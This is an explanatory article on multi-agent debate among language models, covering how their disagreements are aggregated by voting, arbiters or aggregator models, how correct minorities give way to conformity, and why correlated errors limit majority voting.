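# How disagreement among debating language models is aggregated, and what happens to minority positions

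## What a debate between language models is, and why the agents disagree

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting one answer from several language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In a debate, several models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. They may still disagree when the revising stops, so a last step, called aggregation, combines their answers into one. This can be as simple as counting votes, or another language model can read everything and write the reply.

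Each participant in the debate, called an agent, is a language model or a separately prompted copy of one. Elsewhere in AI, "agent" often means a system that acts on its own, such as by browsing the web or running programs, but an agent in a debate only needs to write answers. Most of the difficulty comes from an agent that still disagrees with the others at the end. Often it has made a mistake that the others avoided. But sometimes it is a correct minority, meaning that it has the right answer while most of the other agents have a wrong one. Whether the debate's final answer is right then depends on how the aggregation step treats that agent's answer.

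### The procedure

In May 2023, two groups published the idea of having language models debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and update their own. They reported better arithmetic and fewer invented facts than with a single copy. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) had two debaters argue "tit for tat", with a third model as judge.

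Liang and colleagues' second debater disagrees because its instructions require it to. The standard procedure is closer to the other design because it doesn't instruct any agent to disagree. Disagreement therefore provides some information about either the question or the agents.

The debate starts with a blind round, in which every agent answers without seeing what the others have written. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call this Round 0 and use it to keep the agents' opening answers from influencing one another and to provide a baseline for measuring every later change in their answers.

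The agents then debate in rounds. In each round, the software that runs the debate pastes the other agents' latest answers, usually with their reasoning, into every agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. The agents exchange only text, so the wording of the request matters a good deal. To get short debates, Du and colleagues asked each agent for an update "based off" the other agents' opinions; to get long ones, they asked it to use those opinions "as additional advice".

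One of their examples shows the steps. The problem asks how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the blind round, one agent sets up the wrong equation, tries values for the number of rubies until one looks plausible, and answers 225. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gives the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the agent that answered 225 adopts the figure of 140 rubies but mistakenly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. The other agent stays at 595. One round later, both answer 595.

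The agents in that debate reached agreement, but the procedure does not guarantee this. Designers therefore cap the number of rounds, and some also end the debate early once every agent has repeated its previous answer.

The agents in a debate can be copies of one model or models from different companies. He and colleagues used one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave each a different role (a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst, an intuitive challenger), and required every agent to state in each round whether it had changed its position and why. Agents can all revise their answers at once or speak in turn, and each can see every other agent's answers or only those of a few neighbours.

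Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the common core into symbols. Take $N$ agents and a question $x$. Agent $i$ gives a blind answer $y_{i,0}$. In round $t$ it produces a new answer from the question and the set $R_i^{(t)}$ of answers it can see from the round before, its own included:

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)})$$

After $T$ rounds a voting function $V$ takes the $N$ final answers and returns one:

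$$y_T = V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$$

When $T = 0$, the debate reduces to a vote on the blind answers, so finding out what discussion adds requires comparing the debate with that vote. A minority position can disappear at two points. An agent may abandon its answer somewhere between $y_{i,0}$ and $y_{i,T}$, or it may keep the answer to the end and lose when $V$ is applied.

### Ways of settling on one output

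A majority vote returns the agents' most common answer. In practice, researchers use the term even when fewer than half of the agents give that answer.

Self-consistency applies the same count to a single model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many worked solutions to one problem from one model, ignored the reasoning, and chose the most common answer. They suspected that the many correct ways to reason through a problem lead to the same answer, while faulty reasoning leads to different ones. The model produces each solution without seeing the others, so the method involves no debate and is a natural baseline for judging it.

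Counting answers works only if a program can tell when two of them are the same. This is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but when they are biographies with different wording, someone first has to decide what counts as agreement.

An aggregator is a language model that reads the agents' answers, including their reasons, and writes a single output, which can be anything that fits in a paragraph. When a debate reaches its limit without a solution, Liang and colleagues' judge acts as the aggregator, reading the whole exchange and extracting a final answer.

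An arbiter has the narrower task of deciding only whether the majority's answer should stand. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a change from the majority's answer to a different one an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and a regression if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. An arbiter need not be a language model. For example, He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier on records of debates, using features such as how often agents switched sides and whether the minority kept bringing new arguments, though some of its inputs are quality scores that a language model assigns. An arbiter also doesn't need a debate. Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ARBITER*, sample ordinary solutions from one model, group them by final answer and treat the largest group's answer as the default.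 They then collect further attempts from the same model and keep the default unless a rival answer gathers more evidence.

Published work does not use these names consistently, and "judge" can mean either an aggregator or an arbiter. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found three common ways of reaching a decision: a majority vote, a judge, and consensus, by which he means that no agent disagrees with the proposed answer. Consensus is a condition for stopping the debate, and it does not determine the answer when one agent still disagrees. Almost every system he reviewed also stops after a fixed number of iterations.

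### Where disagreement comes from

Copies of one model can disagree because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs on the same question can diverge early and produce very different answers. Using different models or assigning different roles adds to the disagreement, as does giving the agents different documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and the model uses them to answer it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* to combine the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an outside store of text. If each agent in a debate receives a different document, as in a system called MADAM-RAG, the agents can disagree even if none of them has reasoned badly.

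The cause of a disagreement matters more to the user than these mechanics, because the right reply depends on the cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the conflicts among web pages returned for a single search query into types, and gives for each type the reply that a person would typically give. These replies are the researchers' own stipulations, but they are hard to dispute, and most of the types also apply to agents that have read different documents. Agents in a debate can also disagree because one of them has made a mistake of its own, which is a source of disagreement that documents do not have.

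The simplest source of disagreement is an agent's own error. The agent that counted 225 gems had the same information as the agent that counted 595. Agents can make such errors even with good documents. When Cattan and colleagues searched for the date the Titanic set sail, one page gave 10 April 1912, and another correctly gave 11 April as the day the ship anchored at Queenstown. A careless reader could mistake the second date for the first. The question has one answer and the evidence supports it, so the output should correct the error and give the answer plainly, without mentioning the rejected figure, which would suggest doubt where there is none.

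An agent can read a document correctly and still give a wrong answer because the document is false. One web page gives the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break* as 4 April 2017, while another gives 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode. An agent that has only the second page will report the wrong date. The output should discard the false source and rely on the reliable one. Outdated pages cause a similar problem. A page that gave the right number of known exoplanets some years ago gives the wrong number now, and Cattan and colleagues recommend that the reply prefer the recent source and perhaps mention the old one.

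Agents can give different answers to an ambiguous question and all be right. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. The basketball player was born in 1963, and the Berkeley computer scientist of the same name in 1956. The output should list both years and say which man each belongs to. For such cases, Cattan and colleagues suggest asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. If so, the reply should combine them rather than present them as a dispute.

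Informed people disagree on some questions, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. Some sources cite small studies in which patients lost weight and needed less insulin, while others advise diabetics against fasting. These conclusions conflict even though no one has made an arithmetic mistake. The output should report the disagreement neutrally and give the basis for each position.

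The four are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got short extracts that named 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of early cars, so the question was ambiguous and the pages weren't wrong. An aggregation step that receives only the three years cannot tell that this is why they differ.

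### One split and three outcomes

Suppose a third agent joins the treasure chest problem, and after the last round two agents answer 560 and one gives the correct answer, 595.

A majority vote returns 560. The user sees a number and no trace of the dissent.

An arbiter decides whether the majority's answer, 560, should stand. If it keeps that answer, the result is the same as with the vote. If it overrides the majority, the user gets the minority's answer, 595. Either way, the user sees only one answer and doesn't learn that the agents disagreed.

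An aggregator's output is less predictable. It may check the sums, find the stray 35 and write 595 with an explanation. It may follow the two agents that agree and write 560. Or it may write that the answer is 560 or 595, which neither of the other methods can do. This last output includes the correct minority answer but gives the user no basis for choosing between the two numbers.

An aggregator should sometimes list more than one answer. If two agents give Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and one gives 1956, a vote returns 1963, which doesn't help someone asking about the computer scientist. An arbiter can choose 1956 instead, but that leaves out the basketball player. Both methods return only one answer, so greater accuracy wouldn't let them handle an ambiguous question properly. An aggregator can name both men. Wang, Prasad and colleagues instruct theirs to provide "all possible correct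 answers", which suits this question, but the aggregator must still recognise that the treasure chest question has only one.

False documents can put the wrong answer in the majority. Suppose two agents each read a page that wrongly gives the basketball player's birth year as 1998, and a third reads an accurate page. The two agents read their sources correctly, but the vote returns 1998 because the search happened to fetch more pages with the false date than with the correct one. Voting can also hide disagreement. If two agents answer yes to the question about fasting and one answers no, the reply is the same as if all three had said yes.

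## How a minority gives way during the debate

In many debates, the dissenting agents have switched to the majority's answer by the last round, so there is no disagreement left to aggregate.

An agent may switch answers because the others' arguments are good, or because it notices its own mistake on a second reading, which it could have done alone. It may also adopt the answer it sees most others give, whatever the arguments for it, which researchers call conformity. A transcript rarely shows which of these happened, because the agent usually writes reasons for its new answer in every case. Researchers therefore compare debates with runs in which the agents see only part of what the others wrote, or none of it.

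### One round of reading the others' verdicts

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models from seven providers judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct or incorrect. Other models had written the programs to solve standard programming exercises, and Shu checked the verdicts by running the programs against a large set of tests. The seven models judged each program in a blind round, then in three rounds of debate. In each debate round, every model read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged the program again. Shu removed the models' names and shuffled their order so that none could defer to a model it recognised.

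Shu permanently dropped a program once a reply about it contained no readable verdict. Of the 600 programs, 291 remained through every round, and the figures below cover only those.

| | Blind round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a unanimous verdict | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Programs on which the majority is right | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Verdicts changed since the previous round | – | 11.78% | 0.74% | 0.10% |
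| Programs decided by one vote | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

About 93% of the rise in unanimity came in the first round of debate. Accuracy hardly changed. The majority verdict went from wrong to right on two programs and never from right to wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce.

After the debate, disagreement among the agents no longer pointed to any of the panel's mistakes. In the blind round before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one agent dissented on 16 of them. After the third round, the majority was wrong about 22, and no agent dissented on any of them.

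Shu also found that 96.3% of the verdicts changed in round 1 moved to the one that most of the other agents had given, leaving aside the few cases in which an agent saw the other six evenly split. Conformity could explain this, but so could agents finding their own mistakes, because the majority was right about more than nine programs in ten. Some individual cases are clearer evidence of conformity. In one, an agent that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection, writing that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

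Closely contested programs were more likely to drop out. Of the 277 that Shu lost in round 1, 31.1% had been decided by a single vote in the blind round, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The 291 survivors are therefore easier than the full set, in which only 25% of the blind verdicts were unanimous, and the data can't show how the agents would have settled the hardest cases. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. The other six models on their own still went from 55.4% unanimity to 95.3% in one round, so Doubao-Seed-1.6 did not produce the main result.

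The study is a single-author preprint, most of it concerns code, and several of the agents are small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini. A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems gave similar results. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### What a second look does on its own

To find out what had led the agents to change their verdicts, Shu reran round 1 from the same blind verdicts with parts of the debate removed or replaced. The comparison covers the 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every version.

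| What each agent received in round 1 | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| (Blind round, for comparison) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% | 91.5% |
| The others' real verdicts, with reasons | about 94% | 100% |

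When the agents reconsidered their verdicts without any contact with each other, 79.6% of the rise in unanimity still occurred. Most of the rise would therefore have happened without a debate, and social pressure is only part of the cause. Showing the agents each other's real verdicts increased the share to 91.5%. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points, but this may not be due to persuasion, since the reasons also make the prompt longer and change its layout.

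The agents changed a similar share of their verdicts in every version, between 10.4% and 11.8%. Shu concludes that the other agents' verdicts mainly affect the direction of the changes, citing the version with random verdicts, where 89.5% of the changes matched the majority of the verdicts shown. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shu made each random verdict "correct" with a probability of 82%, to match the blind round. The majority of the six verdicts shown would therefore be "correct" about 92% of the time and "incorrect" only about 1% of the time, so an agent that had only become more lenient on a second reading would also seem to be following the majority.

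Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the two causes answer by answer. They tested five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic subjects. After a blind round, they ran each copy through parallel versions of the next round on the questions where the copies had disagreed. In the version where each copy reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer in the version where each copy saw the others' choices but not their reasons.

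The 29.3% is a better estimate of conformity than the raw rate of change, which was 46.9% when agents saw the others' choices. But even 29.3% may be too high, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. On a second set of questions, repeated blind calls with identical wording disagreed 22.4% of the time.

Asking agents to reconsider itself leads them to change more answers. On that second set, Hao and colleagues showed agents their earlier answers. The agents changed 8.8% of them after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. Shu's 79.6% might therefore be lower with a prompt that didn't ask agents to reconsider carefully. In both studies, though, counting every changed answer as conformity would greatly overstate how often agents conform.

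Conformity sometimes corrects an agent's mistake. In the 960 cases that met Hao and colleagues' stricter definition of conformity, agents changed from a wrong answer to the right one 349 times, from the right answer to a wrong one 295 times, and from one wrong answer to another 316 times.

### Replacing one vote with a test

Split votes matter to anyone who wants to check the agents' decision from outside. Shu's example is a partial test, which runs each program on a fixed 20% of its test cases and replaces one agent's vote with the result. The test misses bugs that only the other cases would expose, but its result doesn't depend on whether the code looks right.

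Replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the vote was close. Let $s$ be the number of the seven agents that call a program correct, and let the margin be $m = |2s - 7|$. A 4–3 split has a margin of 1, and a unanimous vote has a margin of 7. Replacing one vote changes $s$ by at most 1. A 5–2 majority can therefore shrink to 4–3 but still wins, while a 4–3 majority can become a 3–4 defeat. The expected change in accuracy is

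$$\Delta A = P(m=1)\,\big[P(\text{fix} \mid m=1) - P(\text{break} \mid m=1)\big]$$

where "fix" means that the replacement turns a wrong decision into a right one and "break" means the reverse. However good the test is, it cannot improve accuracy by more than the share of programs that a single vote decides.

Shu replaced each of the seven votes in turn on each of the 291 programs, for a total of 2,037 substitutions per round. Before the debate, eight substitutions changed the decision, all from wrong to right. After the first, second and third rounds of debate, none did. Two programs still had a one-vote margin after round 1, but on both the test result matched the majority. From round 2 onwards, no program had a one-vote margin, so even a perfect test could not have changed a decision.

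The eight changes come from only two programs, each with four votes on the wrong side that the test could replace. The debate also corrected two programs, so this experiment gives little reason to think that debating first reduced accuracy much. It does give a reason to use the test on the blind votes, while there are still close decisions for it to change. An arbiter isn't limited to close decisions, because it can overturn a majority of any size. But if it acts after the debate, it has to find the wrong decisions without split votes as a clue.

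### What happens when the minority is right

The majority was nearly always right in Shu's cohort, so the study contains few correct minorities. Logic puzzles produce more of them. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models puzzles in which every character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents first proposed a role for each character, then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent entered a discussion in the majority or the minority, and whether it was right.

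Agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whatever the model, but those that started in an incorrect majority usually finished with a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in only 3.6%. A correct minority can win over the group only if members of the majority change their minds. These rates are an inexact measure of how often it persuades them, since some of these agents may have had no teammate with the right answer.

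The minority agents were less easily swayed. They were more likely to keep a right answer than to give up a wrong one, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a bias towards an agent's first position. Agents in a wrong majority rarely corrected themselves, but in the study's regression these corrections contributed more to the team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

The teams' success rate also rose after debating, from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% on puzzles with eight. Wu and colleagues varied team size, the mix of models, the length of the debate and several other factors, but they had no condition in which the agents reconsidered alone. Given Shu's result with the second look, discussion may not account for the whole gain. When the final vote produced no consensus, the system also asked a separate model, such as GPT-5, to decide.

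Hao and colleagues tested how much support a right answer needs by constructing the answers that GPT-4o saw from four other agents. When three agents shared a wrong answer and the fourth was wrong too, GPT-4o finished with the right answer in 5.6% of cases. This rose to 14.0% when the fourth agent was right, 61.2% when two agents were right, and 89.2% when three were. The second correct agent made much more difference than the first.

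Good arguments do not reliably make up for a lack of numbers, because bad arguments can persuade too. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues assigned GPT-4o a correct earlier answer and showed it one other agent's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw the answer alone and in 87.0% when it also saw a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted wrong answers less often, but false explanations raised their rates too. The researchers had selected cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

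Keeping the blind answers and preventing agents from switching would have lost more correct answers than it saved in the debates that Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each between three copies of one model. In 253 debates a correct majority became a wrong one, 149 of them in the first round. Returning the blind vote instead of the final one would have prevented 251 of those losses but discarded 804 corrections, in which a wrong majority became a right one.

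So a wrong majority can give way, even among copies of the same model. The 804 corrections may not all be cases of a correct minority prevailing, but there are too many to dismiss. Some of the debates may have started with three different answers, a tie that Li and colleagues broke alphabetically. How often models revise their answers is a poor guide to how often they lose a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, 70.5% and 72.6%, but Llama lost 8.46% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.15%.

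### Changing an answer while still representing its premise

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether agents change their answers while writing out their reasoning, as one might expect if they were working through the others' arguments. Using three small models, they let each agent read the others' responses and then forced it to choose an answer before it wrote any reasoning. They compared this choice with the answer the agent gave when they let it finish.

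When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answer during a debate, their immediate choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when they changed it while reconsidering alone. The other two models showed the same pattern, with 52.4% against 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% against 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, then, the agent makes its choice before it writes its reasoning. The other agents' arguments may still have influenced that choice, because a language model processes them as it reads.

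An agent may also change its answer but continue to compute what led to the old one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for this with questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To reach Madrid, a model has to get from the church to Spain, which the text never mentions. The agent first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted agents all give the same wrong answer, Rome.

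As the agent begins its second answer, Ni and Zou look for the premise, Spain, in the model's internal activity. They use the Jacobian lens, a method that converts activity in a model's inner layers into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce. They measure how often the premise ranks in the top 100 of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 entries, then subtract how often an unrelated entity does. The maximum score is 1, and a score near 0 means that the premise shows up no more often than the unrelated entity. They fixed the layers and the main hypotheses for each model before running its final tests.

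An agent that can see its own first answer, "Madrid", in the transcript might infer Spain from it, so Ni and Zou repeated the test with that answer hidden. The premise scores below are for the agents that gave in to the wrong majority.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
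| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With their earlier answers hidden, all four models still represented the premise of the right answer while stating the majority's wrong answer. The highest score in the table, 0.85, comes from only 54 agents, because Qwen3.5-4B seldom gave in when it could see its own answer. Hiding that answer raised its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. This small design choice can therefore have a very large effect on how long dissent lasts, but not always in the same direction, since Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

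Ni and Zou warn that a model can represent a premise without believing it. It may compute "Spain" because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, without this affecting its answer. To test whether the premise does affect the answer, they artificially strengthened it inside agents that had given in. At the best setting, this made the original answer the most likely continuation in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. This part of the study was exploratory, and they picked the best setting after seeing the results.

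A low score doesn't show that an agent sincerely changed its mind either. When a coordinator ordered the agents to report a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the premise almost disappeared from three of the four models. Ni and Zou also never asked the agents in private what they thought, so their results can't establish that an agent was withholding dissent, which means stating the majority's answer while giving a different one in private.

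The experiment also differs from an ordinary debate in that the scripted agents repeat one sentence without arguing for it, and the questions, between 3% and 9% of the collection, cover only facts that a model already knew. When Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely, only Llama produced enough cases to analyse, 29 agents with an average score of 0.20. Reading the models' internal activity did not recover the lost answers either. For all four models, a vote based on those readings in the first round of the free debates was no more accurate than a vote on the stated answers.

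### Why similar models settle on the majority's answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical reason to expect the majority to win. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea, which they call a concept, from the text it is given and then writes an answer that fits that concept. In the treasure chest problem, a concept might be one reading of how the numbers of gems relate to one another.

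Write $\theta$ for a concept, $x$ for the question and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the agents' latest responses. With the symbols for each model's own parameters left out, the probability that an agent gives the new response $z'$ is

$$P(z' \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P(z' \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Without the final product, the formula describes an agent answering alone. The product, which Estornell and Liu call the skew, represents the debate's influence. It raises the weight of any concept under which the responses the agent sees are likely, and every repetition of an answer multiplies that weight again.

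Suppose five agents give one answer and a sixth gives another. Suppose also that each of the five responses is twice as likely under the majority's concept as under the dissenter's, and that the dissenter's response is twice as likely under its own concept as under the majority's. The six responses then multiply the odds in favour of the majority's concept by $2^5/2 = 16$. If the question alone had led the dissenter to favour its own concept by ten to one, it would now favour the majority's by 1.6 to one, even though no agent has offered a new argument.

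Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows without limit, the next answer comes to depend only on the concept behind those responses, and not on the question. They prove that when all the agents are copies of one model, the probability that another round changes the leading concept falls towards zero as the number of copies grows. They also prove that the expected accuracy of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception, possibly because they learned from similar text.

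Such a reader errs by treating each response as separate evidence. Five copies of a model that make the same mistake for the same reason provide hardly more information than one, but the formula counts them five times. Only experiments can show how closely real models resemble this reader. Estornell and Liu showed GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral eleven responses at a time and varied how many contained a particular answer. The more often the answer appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it. The effect was weaker when the models saw only five responses selected for variety. These are old models, but GPT-4o responded to numbers in a similar way in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

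The theorems apply only loosely to most debates, which have between three and seven agents, because they describe what happens as the number of agents or responses grows without limit. They also assume that once an agent has settled on a concept, the question and the other responses no longer affect what it writes. This assumption largely excludes cases where an agent checks another's working line by line and finds an error. The 804 corrections among groups of three identical models show that small debates are less static than the limit suggests. A fixed majority is also not a problem when its answer is right.

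A later theoretical paper, *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses physics-inspired models of social behaviour and predicts that a group shifts to a shared bias once conformity passes a critical level, rather than gradually. That level depends on the language models' initial bias and on how random their answers are.

Mixing models does not remove the problem. Shu's seven agents, each from a different provider, still agreed on almost everything after one round. Copies of a single model also lose their independence. Batra and colleagues compared three debating copies with three that reconsidered the same questions alone for the same number of rounds. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after solo reconsideration, depending on the model. The three debating copies were worth close to one independent voter, by a measure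 based on how often they were right or wrong together.

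## Voting rules and the assumption that errors are independent

Voting removes mistakes that only a few agents make, but when most agents make the same mistake, the vote selects it. Language models often make the same mistake even when they have not read one another's answers and so cannot be conforming to a majority.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group of $n$ voters chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and $n$ is odd so that there are no ties. The theorem has two premises. Every voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than ½, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right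 then increases with $n$ and approaches 1. It equals

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With nine such agents, this probability rises to about 0.90.

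Now suppose that on half of the questions the three agents are either all right or all wrong, with a 70% chance of being right. The vote is right 70% of the time on these questions and 78.4% of the time on the others, or 74.2% overall. Each agent is as accurate as before, but voting now adds 4.2 percentage points instead of 8.4. Even with an unlimited number of agents, the vote would be right on only 70% of the first half and nearly all of the second, which limits its overall accuracy to 85%.

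Voters' errors can coincide even when the voters don't influence one another. According to the Stanford entry, anything that affects several votes at once, such as shared evidence or shared concepts, can produce the correlation. A misleading question has the same effect. Suppose that each agent is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which again averages 70%. Even if the agents answer each question independently, a vote among three of them is right 73.6% of the time. Adding agents can't raise this above 75%, because it makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading questions. More generally, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that the accuracy of a vote among repeated samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

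Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that agents' errors are independent and that each agent is right more often than wrong. If the theorem is applied separately to each kind of question, the errors are independent, but the second premise fails on misleading questions because agents usually get them wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues more generally that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both premises at once.

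Voting can work better on questions with more than two possible answers. If 40% of the agents give the right number and the other 60% are spread over many wrong ones, the right number wins without a majority. This was the hope behind self-consistency. It depends on wrong answers being spread out, but they tend to cluster when the questions are multiple-choice.

### Models that make the same mistake

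Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Including right answers would have exaggerated the models' similarity, because good models agree on most of them. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

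Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on their errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Choosing the best model from each of several companies is therefore a poor way to get independent errors. More accurate models may agree more often because they make fewer individual mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions that mislead them all.

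Overlapping training text is a likely cause of shared errors. If a misconception is common on the web, it will appear many times in the training data of models from different companies. But Kim and colleagues didn't measure the overlap, and other causes can look the same. For example, if a test's answer key has a wrong entry, every model that answers that question correctly will appear to share an error.

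An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found similar clustering on the 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, depending on the question.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but that figure overstates what a better voting rule could achieve, because with 15 models choosing from a short list, some will pick the right option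 by luck.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. Let $N$ agents each be right with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two agents' results, where 0 means independent and 1 means always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of agents that are right, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to criticise majority voting, is

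$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

For $n$ independent agents it would be $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose vote share would vary as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$. The three agents that share a draw on half of the questions have $\rho = 0.5$, so they count as 1.5 independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would count as fewer than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for language models that grade other models' answers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves a matching result for accuracy, assuming that one hidden influence affects every agent. The error rate stays above a floor however many agents vote, and this floor rises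 to a single agent's error rate as the influence becomes total.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number of votes for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes.

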